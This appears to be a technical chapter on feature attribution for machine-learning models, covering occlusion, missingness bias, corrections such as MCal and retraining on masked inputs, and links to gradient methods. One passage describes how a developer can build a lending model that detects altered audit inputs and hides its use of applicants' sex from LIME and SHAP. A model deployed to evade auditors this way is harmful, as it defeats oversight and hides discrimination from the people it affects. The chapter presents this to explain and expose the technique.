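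Suppose a classifier gives "The film was great" a 0.95 probability of being positive. A language model suggests "great", "fine" and "dull" for the last word, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the classifier gives the resulting sentences 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10. The weighted average is 0.59, so the effect of "great" is 0.95 − 0.59 = 0.36. If the review continued "and I loved every minute", the language model would rarely suggest "dull", and the classifier would probably predict positive even without "great". The effect of "great" would then shrink, even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

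Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the same idea to explain a language model's response to a prompt. They work with tokens, the words and word fragments that such a model processes. The attribution of a token is

log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ].

The model under study also generates the replacements, so there is no separate generator to train. The model predicts each token only from the words before it, but a plausible replacement must also fit the words after it. Bayes' rule accounts for both by giving each candidate a weight proportional to its probability after the preceding words, times the probability of the rest of the prompt once the candidate is in place.

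The calculation covers every token in the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token prompt requires a million altered prompts. It also needs the model's probabilities, which are easy to get from a model run locally but often not from a commercial service. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven short prompts and eight models, all very small by current standards (at most 1.7 billion parameters).

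In one prompt, a passage about the Cassini space probe began with the word "Passage", which one model split into two tokens. The second, "age", had a negative score, meaning that the response was more probable on average with other tokens in its place. The model's preferred alternative was "entence". Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" made the model's answer more coherent, as did changing it to the nonsense word "Passentence".

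Tokens that were easy to guess from context mostly scored near zero. The scores also depended on how a model splits words into tokens. "Sentence" scored high in models that treat it as one token, but lower in GPT-Neo, which splits it in two. This is probably because each half makes the other easy to guess, so hiding only one removes little information. If so, the two halves behave like the two identical features, and the analyst would have to hide the whole word to see its effect.

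## When the model misreads altered inputs, and how that is corrected

When an analyst hides part of an input, she puts something else in its place. The fall in the model's output score therefore combines two effects, the loss of the hidden content and the model's reaction to the replacement. Occlusion measures only the total and attributes all of it to the hidden feature.

Suppose a black square over a patch of lawn lowers the "dog" logit by 2. The lawn gets an attribution of 2, even though it had no bearing on the prediction. The square's own effect on the logit probably varies from place to place, since a black square hardly shows on a dark coat but stands out on snow. The ranking of patches then partly reflects how conspicuous the square was in each place. If the effect were the same everywhere, it would add the same amount to every patch's attribution, and the ranking would still be correct.

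Something like this probably happened when the classifier stopped recognising the freight car against LIME's grey background. The greyed picture was off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model trained on. *Missingness bias* is a systematic shift in predictions caused by how the analyst blanks out features, not by the loss of their information.

### Comparing class frequencies

One image isn't enough to separate the two effects, as the farmland photograph showed. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a measure that pools many inputs. Run the model on clean inputs and let q(c) be the share for which class c comes out on top. Then hide each feature with some fixed probability, run the model again and let p(c) be the new share. The measure is

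missingness bias = Σ p(c) × log [ p(c) / q(c) ],

where the sum runs over the classes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of frequencies lies from another. It is zero if the frequencies match. If a model labels half of all clean scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 10% of the altered scans "tumour" and 90% "healthy", the bias is 0.37 with natural logarithms.

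The measure requires only the model's predictions, not the correct answers. Because it compares totals, it misses changes that cancel out. If the model in this example changed every "tumour" to "healthy" and every "healthy" to "tumour", it would score zero.

### Crossword puzzles in ImageNet

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They compared two image classifiers of similar size on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so they had to fill the hidden regions and used black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so they left out the tokens for the hidden patches.

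On clean photographs, ResNet-50 and ViT-S both spread their predictions about evenly over the thousand classes. When half the patches were black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's stayed roughly even. Jain and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the predicted class frequencies, which is highest when all classes are equally frequent. If the clean frequencies are exactly even, the fall in entropy equals the divergence defined above.

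When given a photograph of a flatworm with various patches blacked out, the network labeled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", while ViT-S labeled it "flatworm" or "sea slug". The first network was classifying the mask, which resembles a crossword puzzle because both have black squares in a grid.

To test whether the black patches simply hid too much of each object, Jain and colleagues also removed the least salient patches first, using a saliency map from a ResNet-50 as a rough guide to relevance. These patches lie mostly in the background. ResNet-50 still changed its predictions rapidly, whereas ViT-S kept its original prediction with large parts of the image gone. The researchers also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how close in meaning each new prediction was to the original. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's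 predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph.

The same pattern appeared with average and random colours in place of black, with superpixels, and with four other convolutional networks, including one trained to resist adversarial examples. It was weaker with very large patches and with blur. The blur result is hard to interpret because the researchers could still roughly identify completely blurred photographs, so blur may disturb the model less partly because it removes less information.

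Most of these tests hid many patches at once, as LIME, RISE and Kernel SHAP do. Ordinary occlusion hides one patch at a time, and a 16×16 patch covers only half a per cent of the image, so the covering square itself should affect the model's output less. However, losing the content of one patch usually has only a small effect too, and even a slight effect from the square can outweigh it.

### LIME with eight colours

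Jain and colleagues then tested how the bias affects explanations. They ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours, including black and white, made by setting red, green and blue each fully on or off. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured how much the highest-ranked patches overlapped. The overlap was only slightly greater than for random rankings.

Some of this disagreement may not be bias. Each colour makes a different comparison, and LIME had to estimate a coefficient for each of 196 patches from only 1,000 altered images, which leaves a lot of sampling noise. Still, a published map would have highlighted largely different patches if it had been made with green instead of black. With dropped tokens, ViT-S gave the same map every time, as expected, because there was no colour to vary.

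A second test is more informative about ViT-S. The researchers removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how many predictions changed. For ViT-S, removing patches by its own LIME ranking changed predictions fastest, followed by the ranking from a copy trained with a different random seed. Removing patches at random or by ResNet-50's ranking changed few predictions. For ResNet-50, all the rankings changed predictions about equally fast, including the random one. A learned mask of the kind Fong and Vedaldi introduced did no better. The ResNet-50 rankings may still be informative, because the test itself used black patches, which change that network's predictions wherever they fall.

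### Leaving the feature out

Dropping tokens requires a transformer and enough access to its code to change what enters the later layers. The hidden area also has to line up with the tokens. For superpixels and patches of other sizes, Jain and colleagues dropped every token the area touched, which removed somewhat more of the image than they had blacked out for ResNet-50.

ViT-S showed much less bias than ResNet-50 even on images with blacked-out pixels, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. So some of the improvement came from the type of network, and an analyst who can use a vision transformer only through an online service still gets part of the benefit.

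Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, apply the technique to single patches. They remove each of the 196 tokens in turn and record how much the probability of the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the background than on the object.

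A vision transformer normally trains on complete images, so an image with one token removed, leaving 195, is also new to it. Some researchers argue that such an image stays within the model's natural input space, which seems too strong. Their experiments show that the models they tested tolerate missing tokens, but removing tokens does not guarantee the same result in other models.

Kang and colleagues also compared their ratio with one based on adding noise to the object or its background, using 4,375 photographs and three vision transformers. With the average-based ratio, the two approaches agreed on whether a prediction relied mainly on the background for 60% to 80% of the images, depending on the model. The choice of approach therefore changed the answer for at least one image in five. The replacement may not account for all of the disagreement, because the regions also differed slightly: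 one approach used boxes and the other used outlines.

Similarly, in a text model, the analyst can set the attention to a word to zero, so that the rest of the network does not use it while the other words keep their positions. Deleting the word would shift the position of every word after it.

### Training on inputs with gaps

If black squares confuse a model because it was not trained on them, they can be added to its training images. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half the patches removed at random. ResNet-50 then kept its predictions far longer as patches were removed, and its LIME ranking beat the random one, while ViT-S barely changed.

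Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the most careful argument for this remedy in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They first reject the usual argument, that with off-distribution inputs we can't tell whether the score fell because information was removed or because the input looked strange. They reply that for a particular trained model there is no ambiguity, since the analyst replaced the features and the output changed. A model familiar with the altered input would, they argue, be a different model with different training data.

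Hase and colleagues' own objection is that a person who hears that a word was important expects to find out how the model learned from data to treat that word as evidence. On inputs unlike any in training, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to ask about, such as the model's random starting weights. Hase and colleagues call explanations that rely on such outputs "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

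Their example is a language model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the analyst replaces the word with a placeholder that never appeared in this training. The word's attribution is its score minus the placeholder's score. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random starts, both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one copy gives the placeholder 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9, the attribution of "great" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even though the copies may agree on every word in the dictionary.

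I find this persuasive, but it depends on what the reader expects. An engineer who wants to know how a camera will behave with tape over part of the lens is asking about the reaction to a black area, so the uncorrected result is the right one for her.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words from the inputs to two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model on each of two tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and used accuracy to gauge how familiar the altered text was to the model.

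| Removal | Result with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Set attention to the word to zero | Among the two best |
| Replace the word with the model's placeholder | Among the two best |
| Delete the word | Up to 4.7 points below attention masking (RoBERTa, film reviews) |
| Replace the word's internal numbers with zeros | Up to 10.5 points below the placeholder (BERT, film reviews) |
| Average over words that a language model suggests | Regularly more than 10 points below the best |

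The last row is surprising, since suggested words produce the most natural text. But accuracy may be misleading here, because it is scored against the original label, and a suggested word can change which label is correct. If a language model fills the gap in "The film was ___" with "dull" where the reviewer wrote "great", a classifier should predict a negative review.

Their remedy doubles each training batch by including every text twice, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Both copies have the same correct answer. Accuracy on altered text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between methods of removing words almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

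Retraining changed the explanations a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. Removing them lowered the ordinary model's confidence by an average of 56 percentage points and the retrained model's by 32. They conclude that explanations of ordinary models score well partly because strange inputs easily push their confidence to 0 or 1, and they warn against preferring such models as "more easily explained".

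Training a model on inputs with hidden words makes such inputs familiar to it, but also changes what the explanation measures. The model does best by learning how probable each answer is given the visible words. Conditional replacement estimates the same quantity, so this training in effect favors conditional over marginal replacement. If two features are identical, the model learns to use either one when the other is missing. Hiding one then has no effect, even if the original model used only that one.

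### Correcting the probabilities

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and it is impossible when the analyst can only send inputs and receive outputs. Two recent methods adjust the model's outputs instead.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 80% of the time when it reports a probability of 0.8. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) show that models are systematically miscalibrated on the altered inputs that explanation methods use, and prove that this harms both local and global explanations.

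Decker and colleagues' correction, ReCalX, builds on temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature. With two classes whose logits differ by 4, the leading class has a probability of 0.98. A temperature of 2 reduces the difference to 2 and the probability to 0.88. ReCalX chooses the temperature adaptively while the explanation is computed. It requires some validation data, and they report that it adds only milliseconds. In their tests, it made explanations more robust and more faithful.

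Temperature scaling can't change which class has the highest logit, so it can lower the model's confidence in "crossword puzzle" but can't change the prediction back to "flatworm". In a two-class model, using the same temperature for every altered image also leaves the occlusion ranking unchanged, because dividing all the logit gaps by the same number preserves their order.

### Correcting the classes with MCal

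Sridhar and colleagues allow a more flexible correction. Their method, MCal, takes the logits z that the model gives for an altered input and replaces them with

Wz + b,

where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants, one for each class. With four classes this requires 16 weights and 4 constants, and the model itself stays as it was. If black patches always raise the logit for "healthy" by 2, a constant of −2 for that class cancels the shift.

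To find W and b, the analyst runs the model on pairs of clean and altered inputs. She then adjusts W and b until the corrected output for the altered input assigns as much probability as possible to the class the model chose for the clean one. This objective, the cross-entropy, is convex in W and b, so the search can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the best fit. In the researchers' tests, each fit took five seconds or less. Because the bias grows with the share of features hidden, they recommend a separate W and b for each share.

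MCal was tested on eight medical datasets: three sets of images with a vision transformer, two sets of exam questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tables with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The figures are divergences between class frequencies, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Retrained on altered inputs | Built-in handling of gaps | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
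| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (tissue images) | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
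| CTG (fetal heart recordings, table) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest figure on seven of the eight datasets, but retraining did better on the eighth, brain MRI. As expected, temperature scaling left the figure almost unchanged on seven datasets.

Two results in the column for built-in handling are surprising. XGBoost accepts missing values directly by sending them down a default branch at each split, but this more than doubled the bias on two of the three tabular datasets. Perhaps the training data had too few missing values for XGBoost to learn useful defaults. Masking the vision transformer's attention, which worked well on ImageNet, helped only slightly on two sets of medical images and made results worse on the third.

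MCal's lead over retraining deserves some caution. The versions in the table are given the share of the input that is missing, while the retrained model has to handle every share. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal typically did worse than retraining when it used a single W and b for all shares. In addition, the constants in b ensure that, at the best fit, the average corrected probability of each class on the altered training inputs equals that class's frequency on the clean ones. This doesn't guarantee a low bias figure, because the bias measure counts top classes instead of averaging probabilities, but it means that MCal is fitted to nearly the same quantity that the table reports.

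The evidence that explanations improve is weaker. After correction, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on the MRI scans preserved more of the model's original confidence, and LIME gave less weight to the borders of the scan. On a single exam question put to GPT-4o-mini, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance, which makes medical sense. MCal also needs logits, which many commercial services don't provide. With a thousand classes, W has a million entries and can easily overfit.

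### Should the frequencies stay the same?

The bias measure counts any change in class frequencies as a fault, even though hiding evidence should change some predictions. Suppose half of all scans show a tumour in one spot, and the analyst hides half of every scan at random. A perfect reader would still see half of the tumours. Among the remaining scans, a third have a hidden tumour and two-thirds have none, so her best guess for each is "healthy". Her share of "tumour" answers falls from 50% to 25%, which gives a missingness bias of 0.13 although she has made no avoidable error.

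The uncorrected figures in the table run from 0.10 to 0.19, so a value of that size doesn't establish a fault. This may also explain why attention masking did so little for medical images, since a scan with its tumour hidden looks healthy, whereas half a photograph of a dog doesn't look like a maze. Sridhar and colleagues have other evidence of a fault, however. In one scan, the prediction changed to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible, and predictions still drifted towards "healthy" when they avoided hiding the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

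Comparing average probabilities would avoid the problem. The perfect reader gives a tumour probability of 1 to the quarter of scans where she sees a tumour and ⅓ to the rest, so the average is still ½. The average stays the same for any model whose probabilities are right given what is visible, however much the analyst hides. A shift in the average probability is therefore better evidence of bias than a shift in the top classes.

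### Is it still the same model?

Jain and colleagues object to retraining because a result for the retrained model might not hold for the original. A bank that has turned somebody down, for example, can't explain the decision with a model it trained afterwards. The objection stands even when the two models agree closely on ordinary inputs. Frye and colleagues' two census networks agreed on almost all the data, but only one responded to the entry for sex.

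The objection no longer applies if the bank trains its model on inputs with gaps from the start and uses that model for its decisions, as Hase and colleagues recommend. The bank then explains the same model it runs, though that model is slightly less accurate. Dropping tokens also avoids the objection because it doesn't change the model's weights.

Output correction falls somewhere in between. The original model still processes the altered input, but the attribution comes from the model and the correction combined. If MCal lowers the "healthy" logit by 2 whenever a quarter of the scan is black, the result describes what the model would have done without its bias towards "healthy" on such scans, even though that bias is part of the model. This seems acceptable for finding which parts of a scan carried the evidence, provided the analyst reports the correction. However, if the model gives identical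 logits for two altered scans, one with the tumour visible and one without, no choice of W and b can distinguish them.

### Models that behave differently under test

A developer can also exploit this bias deliberately. Sridhar and colleagues cite *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, among the work on models that conceal their use of attributes such as race or gender. Altered inputs often look different from real ones, so such a model can detect them and treat them differently.

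Suppose a lender's model contains two rules and a detector. If a row looks like a real applicant, the model rejects women. If the row looks altered, the model rejects anyone with a short credit history. Kernel SHAP builds nearly all of its rows by mixing values from different people, so its surrogate reflects the rule about credit history. Occlusion also fails to single out sex. The model rejects the real row for a woman with a long credit history, but whichever feature the analyst replaces, the detector flags the row as altered and the model accepts her, so every feature gets the same attribution.

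Unlike the second census network, the lender's model does respond to the entry for sex, and it does so for every real applicant.

None of the corrections would expose this lender. MCal could only rescale the outputs of the credit-history rule, which does not use the applicant's sex. Conditional replacement makes the deception harder because plausible rows are harder for the detector to distinguish from real ones. An auditor with enough real cases can also avoid altered inputs by comparing the model's decisions for men and women with similar records.

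## How occlusion relates to gradients and integrated gradients

Every method so far runs the model on inputs with something missing or replaced. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and requires only the real input. Gradients sometimes predict the results of occlusion, and then they save a lot of computation, because one backward pass through a neural network computes the gradient for all the features at once.

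### From a small step to a full replacement

Moving feature i by a small step h changes the output by about h times the gradient. For a smooth model, the Taylor series gives the rest of the change:

f(x with i moved by h) − f(x) = h × g + ½h² × c + terms in h³ and higher powers,

where g is the gradient for feature i and c is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes.

For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the gradient is 6 and the curvature is 2. Moving x to 2.9 changes the output by −0.6 (the gradient term) + 0.01 (the curvature term) = −0.59, so the gradient term alone is off by less than 2%. Occluding x by replacing it with 0 changes the output by −18 + 9 = −9, so the gradient term alone is twice the actual change.

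The gradient's prediction is off by at most ½βh², where h is the step from the actual value to the replacement and β is the largest absolute value of the second derivative between them. For x², this limit is 9, which equals the error above.

Without some limit on which functions the model can compute, its gradient at one input gives no information about its output at another. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves this for polynomials of unrestricted degree. Whatever labels are chosen for a finite number of other inputs, some polynomial fits them all and also matches the model's output and gradient at the original input. The gradient becomes informative if the analyst can assume that the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly.

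### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show that the gradient can be 0 even when occluding the input changes the output. ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but replacing x with 0 lowers the output by 1.

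Adding more terms of the Taylor series doesn't help, because the second and all higher derivatives at x = 2 are also zero. The output changes only below the bend at x = 1. The same problem arises for the loan applicant with five missed payments, who was two payments past the cap.

Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a defect that rules gradients out as attributions. They require that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Occlusion meets this requirement because its attribution in that case is the difference between the two outputs.

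Smooth functions can saturate too. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, describe this problem for the input tokens of language models. They use the function log(1 + exp(z)), which is almost flat when z is well below zero. Their remedy includes a measure of curvature, but where this function is almost flat, its curvature is also close to zero. Moving z from −10 to 5 raises the output by 5.0, while the estimate from the gradient and curvature terms together is less than 0.01. HETA also masks each token in turn and measures how far the model's predictions shift, so it doesn't rely on derivatives alone.

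Conversely, occlusion can give a feature zero importance even when its gradient is large. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, point out that a wave function can have the same value at the original input and at the replacement value. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so replacing 1 with 0 gives an occlusion effect of 0. Yet the gradient at x = 1 is about −3.14, and a small change to x would alter the output noticeably.

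### Saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients

Analysts turn gradients into attributions in several ways. Here, g(i) is the gradient of the output score with respect to feature i, x(i) is the feature's value and b(i) is its baseline.

- Saliency is the absolute value of g(i).
- Gradient × input is x(i) × g(i).
- Integrated gradients are [x(i) − b(i)] × the average of g(i) along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x.

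The table applies all of them, and occlusion, to the three functions above with a baseline of 0.

| Function and input | Saliency | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² at 3 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| sin(πx) at 1 | 3.14 | −3.14 | 0 | 0 |

Saliency discards the sign, so it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Gradient × input keeps the sign and is the first-order Taylor estimate of how much the output falls when a feature is replaced with zero. People first used it to make maps sharper. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that it remains unclear how much of that sharpness comes from the photograph, since the gradient is multiplied by its pixel values.

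Integrated gradients can give a nonzero attribution even when the function is flat at the input, because they average the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input and multiply that average by the change in the input. For x², the gradient rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 6 at the input, so the average is 3 and the attribution is 3 × 3 = 9. For the saturating function, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

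The last two columns agree in every row, as they always do with a single feature, because the average slope times the distance is the total change. In practice, the analyst approximates the average slope using a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradient computations. Unlike the number of model runs in occlusion, this number doesn't grow with the number of features.

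### Moving one feature or all of them

With several features, the two methods average different gradients. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion with a zero baseline equals

x(i) × the average of g(i) while feature i alone moves from 0 to x(i).

Occlusion changes only x(i) and keeps the other features at their actual values. Integrated gradients also multiply x(i) by an average of the gradient with respect to x(i), but take that average as all the features move together from 0 to their actual values.

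The product x1·x2 at (1, 1) shows the difference. The gradient for x1 is the current value of x2. Occlusion keeps x2 at 1 while x1 changes, so the average gradient is 1 and x1 gets an attribution of 1. Under integrated gradients, x2 rises from 0 to 1 along with x1, so the average gradient is ½ and x1 gets ½. By symmetry, x2 gets the same attribution as x1 under each method.

In the square with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1), integrated gradients follow the diagonal. Occlusion of x1 follows the edge from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and occlusion of x2 follows the edge from (1, 0) to (1, 1). No single route from baseline to input contains both edges, so the two occlusion effects need not add up to the total change in the output. Attributions computed along any single route do add up to the total change, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

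Shapley values are the average over every route along the edges. They also give ½ and ½ for the product, but the two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs, at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |

Along the straight line, x1 is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients assign it all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of the first two rows is "somewhat subjective". An argument against the first row is that integrated gradients can change abruptly between nearby inputs. For max(x1, x2), they assign all the credit to x1 at (1, 0.9) and all of it to x2 at (0.9, 1), although the output is the same. Shapley values change only from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55.

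Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that the mixtures of input and baseline used for Shapley values may look very different from the training data and could produce artefacts. The straight line has the same problem. With a black baseline, it passes through darkened copies of the whole photograph, and the darkest are as unusual as a photograph with a hole in it.

### What the next dollar earns and what the investment earned

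A gradient and an occlusion effect can rank features in opposite orders even if the model is a plain weighted sum with no saturation at all. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for capital after ten years, based on two investments:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2.

Somebody has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar is far better spent on the second. But the first investment accounts for 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 of the final capital, and the second for 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, which is a misprint, since its own total is $115,000.)

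Ancona and colleagues call the gradients *local* attributions and the dollar contributions *global* ones, although both are local in the more common usage. Gradient × input is global in their sense. For this formula, it gives $105,000 and $10,000, the same as integrated gradients and occlusion.

Which ranking is useful depends on what the person can do. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the gradients, but they don't help an accountant explain last decade's returns. Ancona and colleagues think people usually want an explanation to show the effect of a feature's presence. They associate gradients with the search for adversarial examples, where the aim is to change the output while changing the input as little as possible.

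### Sensitivity-n

The product x1·x2 raises the question of what the attributions should add up to. Ancona and colleagues propose a test called Sensitivity-n, which an attribution method satisfies if, for every set of n features, their attributions sum to the fall in the output when all n are replaced with zero.

An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if the attributions of any n features sum to the change in output when those features are removed together. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. Integrated gradients satisfy Sensitivity-n when n is the total number of features, because that is completeness. For a product of two features, occlusion's attributions match the change from removing either feature alone, but their sum doesn't match the change from removing both. Integrated gradients match only the change from removing both.

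Ancona and colleagues state that no method they list can satisfy the test for every n unless the model is linear. The proof extends the earlier argument about the maximum to any two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For such features, attributions that pass at n = 1 have the wrong sum at n = 2.

Linearity is a stricter condition than occlusion and integrated gradients need. The function x1² + x2² is not linear, but its features don't interact. At (3, 3), both methods attribute 9 to each feature, and removing both features lowers the output by 18, so the methods pass for every n. Gradient × input attributes 18 to each feature and fails. The conflict can also first appear with more than two features. For max(x1, x2, x3) at (1, 1, 1), removing any one or two inputs changes nothing, so attributions of zero pass at n = 1 and n = 2 and fail only at n =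 3.

### Where each method predicted removals best

Since no attribution method passes the test in every case, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes to passing. For a given input and a given n, they drew 100 random sets of n features, replaced each set with zero and recorded the fall in the output. They computed the correlation between these falls and the sums of the attributions in each set, and averaged it over 1,000 inputs per dataset. They varied n from one to about 80% of the features.

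| Data | Networks |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | A fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four activation functions |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A convolutional network |
| ImageNet photographs | Inception V3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | A shallow network and an LSTM, which reads the words in order |

Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features. In every experiment, its correlation was highest at n = 1 and fell steadily as n grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients for larger sets, where interactions between features matter more. On the simpler models, occlusion's correlation stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets.

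The result at n = 1 follows from the definition of occlusion, so only the larger sets provide evidence. For those sets, neither method's definition determines how well its attributions predict the effect of removing, say, a third of the pixels.

For the shallow network on film reviews, all the methods gave equivalent results, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. That network was close to linear because it in effect added up a separate contribution from each word. On Inception V3, which was much harder, all the gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, often got the sign of an effect wrong and produced noisy maps.

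Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients and occlusion on an image of the digit zero. Integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle, and occlusion did not. When they removed pixels one at a time in the order each method ranked them, occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking by integrated gradients had the larger effect. Their explanation is that no single empty pixel matters much, since its neighbours are empty too, but that many of them together help to identify a zero.

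The replacement value probably contributed. Background pixels had a value of −1 and stroke pixels a value of 1, so replacing a background pixel with zero turned it grey and drew a faint mark inside the digit. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding marks to the empty space as well as the effect of losing information about it.

### Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs

Part of the speckle in gradient maps comes from ripples in the model's output that are too small to matter. Suppose f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x). The output stays within 0.1 of the line y = x, but its gradient swings between −4 and 6. At x = 1, gradient × input is 5.8, whereas replacing x with 0 lowers the output by only 0.97.

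*SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces noise in the gradient by averaging the gradients of many copies of the input, each with random noise added. In the example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 spans several ripples, so their slopes cancel and the average gradient is almost exactly 1. The same averaging works with any gradient-based method, including integrated gradients. For images, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the sharpest maps came from noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range.

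SmoothGrad gives the same attributions as a continuous version of LIME if both use the same noise and enough samples. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. Their version, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of switching them off, then fits an ordinary least-squares line with no distance weights and no limit on the number of coefficients.

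With one feature, the slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of the input and output divided by the variance of the input. This ratio equals the average gradient when the noise is Gaussian, a result known as Stein's lemma. For x² at 3, the slope and the average gradient are both 6, whatever the amount of noise.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the result on simulated points, 10,503 Polish companies and 12,330 online shopping sessions, using small neural networks. About 100 samples were enough for the two methods to agree, far fewer than the theory requires. They also prove that the attributions can't change abruptly between nearby inputs, and that the limit on the change gets tighter as the noise grows. But with more noise, the attributions also describe a wider region and reveal less about the input itself.

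The theorem is stated for any function, but it needs a model whose output has no jumps. In a model such as a decision tree, whose output changes only in jumps, gradients miss effects that perturbation detects. Suppose a tree's risk score jumps from 0 to 1 once an applicant's debt share passes 40%. The gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold, so SmoothGrad gives zero. C-LIME compares outputs on the two sides, and with noise of 5 percentage points it finds a slope of about 0.08 per point for an applicant right at 40%.

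The equivalence between SmoothGrad and C-LIME also doesn't extend to occlusion. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never reaches the bend at x = 1, so SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give practically zero, while occlusion gives 1. Increasing the standard deviation to 1 raises both to 0.16.

### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

Han and colleagues extend this idea to eight methods. They treat each method as a linear approximation of the model. The methods differ in which inputs the approximation must cover and whether it must match the model's outputs or its gradients.

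| Method | Inputs over which the approximation has to hold | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise around the input, shrinking towards none | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise around the input | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise around the input | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
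| Occlusion | The input with single features set to zero | Outputs |
| LIME | Random on-or-off masks, mostly near the original | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random on-or-off masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |

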